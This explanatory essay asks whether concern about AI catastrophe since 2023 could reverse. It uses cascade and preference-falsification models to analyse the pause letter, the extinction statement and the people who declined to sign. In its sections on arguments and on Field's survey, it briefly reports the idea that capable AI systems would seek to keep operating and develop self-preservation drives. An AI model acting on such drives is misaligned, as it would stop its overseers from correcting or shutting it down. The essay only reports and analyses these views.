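# Could the rise in concern about AI catastrophe since 2023 reverse?

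## How agreement can reverse when it rests on few signals

Concern about AI catastrophe is the fear that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. It became a mainstream political subject in 2023, when many prominent AI scientists and company heads publicly warned of it and governments took it up. Governments gave it less attention in 2024 and 2025, then returned to it in 2026. It is still unclear whether the concern rests on a few pieces of shared evidence, and so could collapse about as fast as it spread, or on judgements that people reached separately and would keep if the public mood changed.

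Stated concern, held estimates and policy salience can each rise or fall without the others. Stated concern is what people say publicly about AI catastrophe, by signing a statement, giving a speech or resigning from a company. A held estimate is the probability of AI catastrophe that a person gives in confidence, for instance in an anonymous survey. Policy salience is how much attention governments and legislatures give to the subject. A minister can drop the subject from a summit agenda without any scientist having changed her mind, and a researcher can stop signing letters because his employer dislikes them while privately worrying as much as before. A fall in concern does not always mean that the concern had weak foundations, since concern ought to fall if good evidence arrived that advanced AI systems are easy to control. From here on, "unwinding" means a large, fast fall in concern that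 the new evidence does not justify.

### Rational copying

Economists have a precise account of how such a fall can happen among people who all reason well. Two papers introduced it independently in 1992. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch) models people who decide one after another, each with a little evidence and a view of what earlier people chose. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee) uses much the same setup. In both papers, people see the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. A private signal is evidence that one person has and others can infer only from what that person does, while a public signal is evidence that everyone sees at once.

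Banerjee illustrates this with two restaurants, A and B, and 100 people who must choose between them. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip. All the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine favour B and one favours A, but the person with the A tip chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out what the first tip must have been, sees that it cancels her own, and goes to A because of the 51%. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up in A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had been someone who always follows her own tip, the third would have counted two tips for B against one for A and gone to B, as would everyone after her.

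A run of this kind is an information cascade, in which people each rationally copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, so their choices add no information.

Suppose people decide in turn whether to sign a public warning, and each can see who signed and who declined before them. At the outset, the odds that the warning is warranted are even. Each person has one private signal, which is right 70% of the time. (The 70% is for illustration; nobody knows how reliable an AI scientist's private evidence is.) A signal in favour multiplies the odds that the warning is warranted by 0.7/0.3, about 2.3, and a signal against divides them by the same number. If the evidence balances exactly, the person follows her own signal, as in *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017).

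The first person signs if her signal favours the warning and declines if it does not, so others can infer her signal from her choice. They can infer the second person's signal too, because he follows his own whether it agrees with hers or the two cancel out. Now suppose both have signed. The third person knows that two signals favour the warning, and each multiplies the odds by about 2.3, so the odds are about 5.4 to 1. A contrary signal of her own would only lower them to 2.3 to 1, so she signs whatever her signal is. Others therefore cannot infer her signal from her signature, and everyone after her, even the four-hundredth person, starts from the same 5.4 to 1.

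Odds of 5.4 to 1 amount to a confidence of about 84%, which stays the same however many people join, so the crowd settles on the wrong answer in about 16% of cases. If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel and the process begins again at even odds, so the 16% holds whenever the cascade starts. The first two people agree 58% of the time, and by the tenth person the chance that a cascade has begun is about 99%. One person alone would be wrong 30% of the time. Anyone who could pool 100 such signals would be wrong far less than one time in a thousand, but the signatories' signatures don't reveal the individual evidence that would correct the mistake.

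In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues settle ties with a coin flip, which makes cascades wrong more often. The second signature is weaker evidence because it might come from the coin flip. By their formula, if each person's signal is right 70% of the time, a cascade is wrong about 25% of the time. A crowd of any size is then right only about five percentage points more often than one person alone.

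The odds in the example are for whether the warning is warranted, which is different from a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Someone can be 84% confident that a warning is warranted while putting the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

### Why a small piece of news can reopen the question

In a cascade, 400 signatures on a warning can rest on the evidence of only the first two signatories. If each person's signal is right 70% of the time, those two signals put the odds at 5.4 to 1 in the warning's favour. Suppose everyone then reads a careful study that contradicts the warning and is also right 70% of the time. The study divides the odds by 2.3, leaving them at 2.3 to 1. If the next person's own signal is also contrary, she finds the evidence exactly balanced and declines to sign. Her own evidence affects her decision, which has not happened since the second signatory. This tendency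 of a cascade to stop or reverse after a small public signal is called fragility. Had all 400 people instead voted on their own evidence, with 280 in favour and 120 against, the same study would have offset only one signal out of a net 160, too few to make a noticeable difference.

Reopening the question need not reverse the agreement. After the contrary study, the next person has a 58% chance of receiving a favourable signal. If she does, she signs and the cascade resumes. In the other 42% of cases she declines, the odds return to even, and the crowd is equally likely to settle on either side. The chance that the agreement reverses is therefore about 21%. On these numbers, a fragile consensus will usually survive one mildly contrary study, but the chance of a complete reversal is far higher than such weak evidence would suggest.

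Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that, under the coin-flip rule, even a public signal weaker than a single person's private evidence can break a long-lasting cascade. If private signals are right 70% of the time, a public signal that is right about 57% of the time would be enough. They contrast cascades with uniform behaviour that has other common causes, such as penalties for dissenters or a wish to fit in. Those kinds of conformity become harder to break as more people join, whereas a cascade with millions of followers is no harder to break than when it began.

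Agreement can reverse without any news. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes a case where 100 people have chosen in turn and there is then a 5% chance that the truth itself has changed. That possibility makes the 101st person rely on her own signal again, and the agreement ends up reversing a little over 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the truth does. AI systems change a good deal from one year to the next, so anyone deciding later has reason to suspect that what the early signatories knew is out of date.

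Dissenters also break cascades. In laboratory experiments by Anderson and Holt, which Peres and colleagues cite, most participants behaved as the theory predicts, but many did not, and those people often relied mainly or solely on their own evidence. Peres and colleagues call such people revealers and calculate their effect on a mistaken crowd. If each person's private signal is right 70% of the time, a revealer dissents 70% of the time in a wrong cascade and 30% of the time in a right one. The rate of dissent therefore exposes wrong cascades over time, even though nobody knows who the revealers are. Few revealers are needed, since their ideal number grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

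Fragility also lets a crowd recover from a bad start. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 what happens if occasional public signals reach a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. With no public signals, the chance that the crowd ends in the correct cascade is 0.81. An average of one public signal raises it to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

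Field evidence is harder to interpret than the mathematics. The 1992 paper gives a possible example of a cascade that reversed, in a New Mexico village where 84 growers were introduced to a hybrid seed corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. A swing this sharp is consistent with the theory, but the villagers had eaten the corn by then, and their own experience would explain the reversal without any copying.

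### What the model requires

Signing an open letter fits the theory well because it is a public, yes-or-no choice, and people who sign late can see who signed early. AI researchers mostly express their views in ways that fit the theory less well, and the differences matter.

The cascade in the example depends on people having only two choices, to sign or decline. If the third person could publish a number instead, she would report 70% with a contrary signal and 93% with a favourable one. The fourth person could then work out the third's signal and add it to the count, so the cascade would never form. The standard reference is Lee (1993), *On the convergence of informational cascades*. According to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, mistaken cascades arise whenever people choose among separate options, while choices that shift smoothly with each person's belief keep revealing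 private evidence. Huck and Oechssler (1997), in *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces*, built a simple exception in which a cascade occurs although the choices are continuous. Banerjee's full model is another exception, because a near miss earns nothing, so nobody gains by adjusting a predecessor's choice slightly towards their own evidence.

Offering a few intermediate answers can also fail to reveal what people privately know. The 2021 survey gives an example in which people report a number between 0 and 1 and lose the square of its distance from the truth. If their private signals are right 70% of the time and they can answer only 0 or 1, the first person follows her signal and expects to lose 0.3. If she can also answer one half, she chooses that whatever her signal, because she expects to lose only 0.25, and everyone after her copies an answer that contains no information.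 Five options are much better than three, but if signals are right only 51% of the time, 49 options are no better than three. A questionnaire with a handful of options, including "unsure", may therefore hide private evidence nearly as well as a petition does.

The next condition is visibility, because people can only copy answers they see. Banerjee shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing each other's choices, because everyone behind them would learn more. Confidential surveys of AI researchers hide answers in roughly this way, but respondents have already read the public statements. In the worked example, the third person's own signal alone would leave her 30% confident that the warning is warranted, but the two signatures raise her confidence to 70%, so her confidential answer still includes the first two signatories'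 influence. Held estimates are therefore better, though imperfect, evidence of separate judgement than stated concern is.

People in the model see one another's choices but not the reasons for them, whereas scientists publish their experiments and arguments. If everyone can see everyone's evidence, as the 2021 survey notes, the crowd's belief approaches the truth and cascades do no harm. The theory therefore fits a legislator or journalist who sees well-known names on a list better than a researcher who can read the underlying papers. The survey also reports Smith and Sørensen's proof that a crowd always learns the truth eventually if some members may receive arbitrarily strong private signals. But this can take a long time, and an outsider may be unable to tell very slow learning from none.

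The model also covers only one kind of reversal, because each person in it acts once. When a cascade breaks, the early movers' signatures stand, and only people who have not yet spoken behave differently. The equivalent for AI would be new warnings largely stopping, or new statements on the other side, rather than a rush to retract old ones.

### When people hide what they think

Bikhchandani and colleagues leave out any penalty for disagreement, but the economist Timur Kuran made it central to his account of revolutions. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) describes people who have come to dislike their government but hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification, which means that people misstate their views in public because the truth could harm them socially or professionally. A government that appears unshakeable can then lose its support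 when events, possibly trivial ones, make the opposition look slightly larger. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) applied the idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he also named the Russian Revolution of 1917, the Iranian Revolution of 1979, the Arab Spring, the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump as surprises.

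In an invented example, ten people in a field privately doubt the prevailing view. The first will speak up once one other person has, the second once two others have, and so on to the tenth. Nobody speaks, so the field looks unanimous. If an outsider then voices doubt, the first doubter joins him, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten have spoken. But if the first doubter also waits for two others, the outsider's remark has no effect. The field looks the same in both cases until the outsider speaks, so an observer could not predict whether its agreement would reverse.

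Cascade theorists and Kuran disagree about how often agreement is so fragile that a small shock could reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue in the 2021 survey that rational people who copy one another tend to reach this fragile state, because a cascade begins as soon as the evidence is barely strong enough to justify copying. They think agreement maintained by social penalties withstands small shocks except under very special conditions. If they are right, a consensus sustained by preference falsification will usually last but will occasionally collapse, and these collapses will be hard to predict.

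People may overstate or understate their concern. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives the examples of an official who thinks a waste spill is harmless but voices deep concern so as not to seem insensitive, and a woman who is alarmed but feigns calm because she fears a newspaper columnist could damage her career. Similarly, an AI researcher among worried colleagues may exaggerate his worry, and an employee of a company that sells AI may understate hers. Only exaggeration could make stated concern collapse. Understatement would keep it below what people privately feel and could lead to a sudden rise.

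### When repetition does the persuading

Most people form their views about risk without studying it. Kuran and Sunstein start from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely the more easily they can recall an example. In an availability cascade, repetition makes a belief easier to recall and therefore more plausible, and people repeat it more often as it becomes more plausible.

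Both earlier mechanisms contribute to it. The paper's main illustration is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. Two residents say that the place is dangerously contaminated. A third doesn't believe it, but says he agrees so that nobody can call him stupid or callous. A fourth sees that everyone who has spoken seems alarmed, takes the third's pretence as evidence, and becomes sincerely alarmed. She would have felt safe had she known what he really thought.

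Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start such cascades availability entrepreneurs. Their examples come from both sides of politics, and include corporations that publicise startling punitive damages awards and environmental groups that publicise Chernobyl. The label doesn't imply bad faith, and the campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. People who fear AI catastrophe and people who fear AI regulation would probably both campaign in this way, and the side that starts out weaker can end up stronger.

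Concern of this sort would fall more slowly than one might expect if Kuran and Sunstein are right that a belief with purely social origins can run very deep and that mass errors may last indefinitely. A resident can be entirely convinced by statistics she has never checked that pollution will kill her neighbours. But her conviction depends on hearing the story again, and a single reassuring newspaper report about a water supply can calm thousands of readers in one morning. On this account, how vivid the news is and how long the coverage lasts should matter much more than how strong the evidence is, so a dull but rigorous study could pass almost unnoticed.

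### When everyone has read the same thing

People can also agree without copying, pretending or being worn down by repetition, because they have relied on the same evidence. Suppose that 100 researchers all read one study, which is right 70% of the time, and each concludes independently that a warning is warranted. The effective number of judgements, meaning how many independent opinions a set of correlated opinions is worth, is one. The correct odds that the warning is warranted are therefore about 2.3 to 1, but an observer who mistook just ten of the researchers for independent witnesses would raise those odds to the tenth power and arrive at about 4,800 to 1.

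Something very similar happens in the cascade model. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues considers a public signal that arrives before anyone has decided and is slightly more accurate than each person's private evidence. Everyone, starting with the first person, follows it regardless of their own evidence. The same happens if the best-informed person goes first, because the others defer to her. In both cases, the crowd ends up worse informed than if there had been no public signal or the expert had waited. Some courts seem to have been designed to avoid this problem. Judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority so that the juniors could not simply follow their elders. When the most eminent signatories of a statement sign first, the order is the opposite.

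If a second study of equal quality contradicts the one that all 100 read, the odds fall from 2.3:1 to even for all 100 on the same day. The fall may be entirely reasonable, even though it looks like panic to an outsider, because the second study cancelled the only evidence anyone had. In that case the fall is not an unwinding. The earlier impression of overwhelming support was unreasonable.

Confidential surveys don't protect against this kind of reversal. Anonymity removes the pressure to pretend and prevents respondents from copying each other, but if they all draw on the same few papers, their private answers are as correlated as their public ones. If privately held estimates stayed steady for several years, that would therefore be evidence against copying and pretence as the source of stated concern. It would show much less about the shared evidence, unless something had happened in those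 years to test that evidence.

### What mildly contrary news would do

The four accounts predict different responses to public news that contradicts the prevailing view but is only about as informative as one expert's private evidence. If people had formed their views separately and on different evidence, such news would have little effect. The table shows what should happen instead under each account. The entries on policy salience are the least certain, because governments can lose interest for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of the risk, such as an election or a trade dispute. A fall in policy salience alone is therefore consistent with every row.

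| Account | Stated concern | Held estimates | Policy salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | New statements divide; agreement usually recovers but sometimes flips | Slip at once, and fall far only if public agreement flips | Follows stated concern |
| Preference falsification | Usually no change; occasionally a sudden, large fall as hidden doubters speak | Hardly move, because the doubters were already sceptical | Follows stated concern, so any drop is abrupt |
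| Availability cascade | Little change while coverage of the danger continues; falls once another story displaces it | Fall with coverage, mostly among people who have no evidence of their own | Falls with coverage, whatever experts think |
| Shared evidence | Falls across the whole group at about the same time | Fall together, in step with stated concern | Falls if officials relied on the same evidence |

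## How public warnings about AI catastrophe spread in 2023

The 2023 warnings came after the American company OpenAI released two products that anyone could try, the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the cascade model, both releases were public signals, because specialists and ministers could see the same systems at work. Whether a cascade then formed depends on who could see whose names on the warnings, what signing committed a person to, and whether signers treated earlier names as evidence.

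### The pause letter

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories learned of the letter when asked to sign it.

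For weeks before publication, the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures, who had no public list of signatories to follow. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two days later, the institute claimed that over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. The total passed 50,000 within two months, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023).

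The thousands who signed later fit the cascade model best, because they made a yes-or-no choice with a list of famous names in front of them. An important difference is that people in the worked example could see who had declined as well as who had signed, while visitors to the institute's page couldn't see how many people had been asked and refused. Some of the names were also false. Somebody shared the embargoed text early, and until the institute tightened its checks, people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed.

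Struckman and Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed the letter. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope that the letter would bring about a six-month pause, and a large majority did not believe the apocalyptic scenario in parts of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and worried about polarisation and phishing emails. Others hoped to give companies an excuse for caution or to prompt regulators to act. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about extinction, and he thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build systems beyond GPT-4. The paper is coursework without peer review, and only about a quarter of those contacted took part, so the proportions are rough. Even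 so, a signature on the letter was clearly a poor guide to how likely the signer thought a catastrophe was.

One interviewee did mention the other signatories. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a researcher at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but signed because "given the main signatories" it could have a public impact. He used their names to judge how many people would listen, not whether AI was dangerous, as he would have in a cascade. A mildly reassuring study would not have changed his reasoning, though a loss of public interest in Musk might have.

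### Hinton's resignation and Altman's testimony

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, left Google at the start of May. He said he quit so that he could speak more freely about AI's potential harms. He had also come to think that general AI would arrive sooner than he once expected, when he had placed it decades away (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

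The pause letter had been public for a month when Hinton resigned, so he could see who had signed it. His resignation is still hard to explain as copying, because resigning meant giving up far more than signing a letter, and few people were in a position to do the same. His stated reason fits Kuran's account of preference falsification better, because he said his job had kept him from publicly expressing the full extent of his concern. Lichtenberg adds that the warning had no public backlash against AI to build on and therefore had to persuade people on its merits.

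In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) met President Biden and Vice President Harris. Altman then testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that he told the senators the technology could "go quite wrong" and asked for regulation. He also supported licences for companies that make the largest models. A few days later he and two colleagues proposed an international safety body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, though neither his testimony nor the proposal bound OpenAI to do anything.

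Altman was probably not copying the letter's signatories. The Future of Life Institute had pointed out in March that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind already acknowledged the risks, and the letter cited this as support. A senator who treated the letter and Altman's testimony as separate evidence was therefore counting the company heads' opinion twice, at least in part.

### One sentence and 350 names

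On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The number later passed 500, according to TIME's article *Dan Hendrycks*.

The way the organisers collected these names comes closer to the cascade model than anything else that year. They first showed the sentence to a few eminent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed. Each person could only sign or not sign, and the best-known people went first. Roose does not report how much engineers at the laboratories knew about earlier signatures when they signed. The public saw the names all at once, so people outside could not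 have copied one another while the list was growing.

On the page carrying its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explained that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to "create common knowledge" of how many took those risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. If he was right, the signatures revealed judgements that already existed, and a contrary study would have shaken those judgements much less than it would shake a cascade. But he was not a neutral witness, and outsiders could not check what people had told him in private.

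A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, complained that the organisers were not publishing new signatures. He argued that academics needed to know who at their own university had signed, because few of them would ever work with Hinton. An organiser replied that the team was publishing new names as fast as it could verify them.

Signing the one-sentence statement in May committed a person to very little. Hendrycks said he had kept it short to unite people who disagreed about the specific risks and the remedies. Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the March letter, which asked those laboratories to stop their largest training runs, but the heads of three of them signed the May statement. People who merely followed famous names would have been as likely to sign in March. Hinton's resignation came between the two, so the smaller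 commitment may not be the whole explanation, but it very likely made some difference.

People with widely different opinions could also sign such a loose commitment. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed it and two days later wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as a modest claim that AI deserved as much effort as future pandemics, and the headlines surprised him. Koppel's 1% rule also shows that someone who thinks extinction very unlikely but intolerable can sign beside someone who thinks it probable, and a reader of the list cannot tell them apart.

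### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio published the fullest account of how a leading scientist came to worry. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August, he described reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that humanity could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but carried on with his work because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away.

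When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he thought neural networks lacked most, although he believed its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also spent more than two years working on his own method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the pause letter.

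Bengio advised on the pause letter and signed it more than a month before Hinton left Google, although the newsletter item *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* presented him as following Hinton in going public. Hinton gave a talk in Cambridge afterwards, in May, and Bengio took from it the further argument that machines that matched the principles of human intelligence would soon exceed it, because digital systems can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can. Human speech carries only about 39 bits a second.

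In the cascade model, Bengio combined public signals (ChatGPT and GPT-4) with a private one (his own research) and with arguments that other people had set out in full. From his account, he does not seem to have simply copied others' views. Hinton gave an argument about bandwidth that anyone can examine and reject, which is not possible with a signature alone. But Hinton and Bengio both shortened their timelines within months of the same releases, so they relied partly on the same evidence. If progress had stalled after GPT-4, both would have had reason to worry less at about the same time. Bengio said in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

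Bengio wrote his account after he had changed his mind, and he warned that biases probably still affected his thinking. He also recalled a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take every precaution. Even if they had agreed on the probability, they could have disagreed about whether to sign a petition.

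### The people who refused

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, did not sign the May statement. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, argued that it was premature to discuss making superhuman AI safe before anyone had a design for a system as capable as a dog. No leader at Meta signed, as the Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Andrew Ng, whose courses had taught machine learning to a large share of the field, did not sign either, and one LessWrong commenter called his the most important missing name. Ng thought AI would help humanity survive pandemics and climate change, and that people should build it faster.

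Counting only signatures can leave out important evidence, such as LeCun's refusal to sign. If the three prizewinners had separate evidence, each as reliable as in the earlier worked example, his refusal would lower the odds that the warning was warranted from 5.4:1 to 2.3:1, while his signature would have raised them to about 12.7:1.

Other critics thought the warnings drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered the pause letter on 29 March with an essay titled *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. After the May statement, Narayanan, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard argued that most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they wrote, more urgent risks deserved more weight, since existing systems were already causing concentrated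 harm and would worsen inequality. Schneier quoted this passage with approval. The Future of Life Institute had replied to the same complaint in March that the two concerns were compatible, and pointed to its support for rules on present harms, including the EU's AI Act.

Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quoted a critic who dismissed the statement as "self-serving hype". The charge is somewhat plausible for company heads, who gain if people believe their products are immensely powerful. It applies much less to Hinton, who gave up his job at Google to speak out, or to Bengio, who was questioning the value of his life's work.

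These objections were public from the first day, and some came from people as eminent as the signatories, which would not happen in a complete cascade. Many of the 50,000 people who signed later, or many readers of headlines, may still have copied the views of others, but the field's best-known scientists remained openly divided.

### What governments did

Campaigners and officials responded quickly. In the week of the pause letter, a campaign group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and the UN agency UNESCO urged governments to adopt its AI ethics framework. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. Two days later, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

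At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They negotiated the text together and issued it at once, so the governments were not copying one another. They did already have the scientists' warnings, and Bengio agreed that month to lead an international report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI.

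The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, judged that existential risk had taken "center stage" in policy that year. At the height of this attention, Harris insisted in a London speech during the summit that discriminatory and faulty systems also felt existential to the people they harmed. Most of the safety work that followed was voluntary, and companies helped set the standards for the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. AI Now concluded that Biden's order acted mainly through what the government itself bought and used. Congress made almost no progress on legislation, and the licences that Altman had supported in May did not become law.

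## How many independent judgements lay behind the 2023 warnings

The 350 names on the extinction statement and the 50,000 on the pause letter are strong testimony only if the signatories formed their opinions largely from separate evidence.

### Counting correlated opinions

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity and each makes some error. Unrelated errors tend to cancel in the average, while errors in the same direction do not. Let r be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to another's and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If v is the variance of one estimate (the usual measure of scatter), the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this by adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between pairs. The average of m independent estimates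 has variance v/m, so the effective number of judgements is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965.

| Average correlation r | Effective number, 350 signatories | Effective number, 50,000 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 78 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

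The 350 signatories amount to about 10 independent judgements if the correlation between their judgements, r, is 0.1, and about 2 if it is 0.5. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out, so at a correlation of 0.1, going from 350 signatures to 50,000 adds about a quarter of one judgement. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem for errors that follow a bell curve in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

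Nobody has measured r, the correlation between the signatories' errors, and doing so would be very hard. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it, since people can agree because they are all correct. Measuring r takes many questions with known answers, but the signatories answered only one question, and its answer may not be known for decades. Researchers do have many such questions when they use AI models to grade other systems' work. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 between the errors of 21 AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent judges.

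An average correlation can also hide groups of similar judges. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than using a new prompt with a family already included. Suppose the 350 signatories fell into seven groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups. Each group would be worth about two independent judgements and the whole list about 14, compared with about two if all 350 belonged to one group.

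The formula describes how accurate an average is, which can differ from how often a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives a model in which everyone either copies one common signal or judges separately. If every signal is right 70% of the time and there is a 10% chance that all 350 people copy the common one, the correlation between any two people is 0.1, and the formula gives about 10 independent judgements. Ten independent people would reach the right majority about 90% of the time. The 350 would do so 97% of the time, because they judge separately in nine cases out of ten, and their majority is then almost always right.

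In this model, 350 people judging separately would split about 245 to 105 and would practically never all agree. If they did all agree, they had almost certainly copied others, and their agreement would count as only one signal. A petition cannot show how opinion split because it leaves out the people who refused to sign.

### The same demonstrations

ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the best-documented common source of the warnings, since Bengio and Hinton both revised their timelines soon after the releases. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed early signatories of the letter and traced nearly all of their fears to how little anyone understands such models. They quote Stuart Russell asking the researcher Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." Alessandro Perilli, a former executive at the software company Red Hat, had worked on automation and never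 felt that it seriously threatened jobs, but said that he now did.

Some interviewees had other evidence. Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, had worried for years about AI research reaching the public without enough review. Phillip Isola of MIT had spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting researcher, so he knew things about the company that most signatories did not.

People who saw the same demonstrations could still make separate judgements about them. Two doctors who read the same X-ray are both affected by any flaw in the image, but one may misread it when the other doesn't. LeCun saw the same chatbots as the signatories and was not alarmed. But if a few months of progress at one company was a poor guide to the next ten years, it would have misled all the signatories in the same direction.

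### The same arguments

Before 2023, the case that AI could escape human control came largely from a small literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in *Superintelligence*, Russell in *Human Compatible*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in essays over many years. A central claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system will pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever its final goal.

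Bengio certainly drew on this literature, since he described reading Russell's book. The evidence is mixed for the signatories of the pause letter, some of whom expressed views that engineers can hold without having read Bostrom. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave Struckman and Kupiec almost exactly Russell's argument, that a system will optimise the objective people specify and they can't know beforehand what it will come up with. But he traced the idea to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, whom he had cited in his own textbook. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the whole business "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway that moved fast and broke things. Barto compared it to letting the public try out a new kind of bridge.

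The one-sentence statement gave no reasons, so it is harder to tell whether most of its signatories reached their judgements independently. A survey of the wider field gives some indirect evidence.

### Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students and some safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. About 10% (111 people) took part, and 87 reached the last part. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, then rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage and rated the statements again.

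The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that anyone could switch off a system that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted AI to surpass the best human scientists sooner than the other group did. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and were more likely to work on safety. These correlations are between the same person's answers to different questions, not between different people's answers, so they can't be used to estimate r.

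Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth seem to have agreed with both statements. The statements did not define a catastrophe, and one respondent had in mind slow harms such as fake news and inequality, so the 77% is not the share who fear extinction or a permanent loss of control. Field also acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

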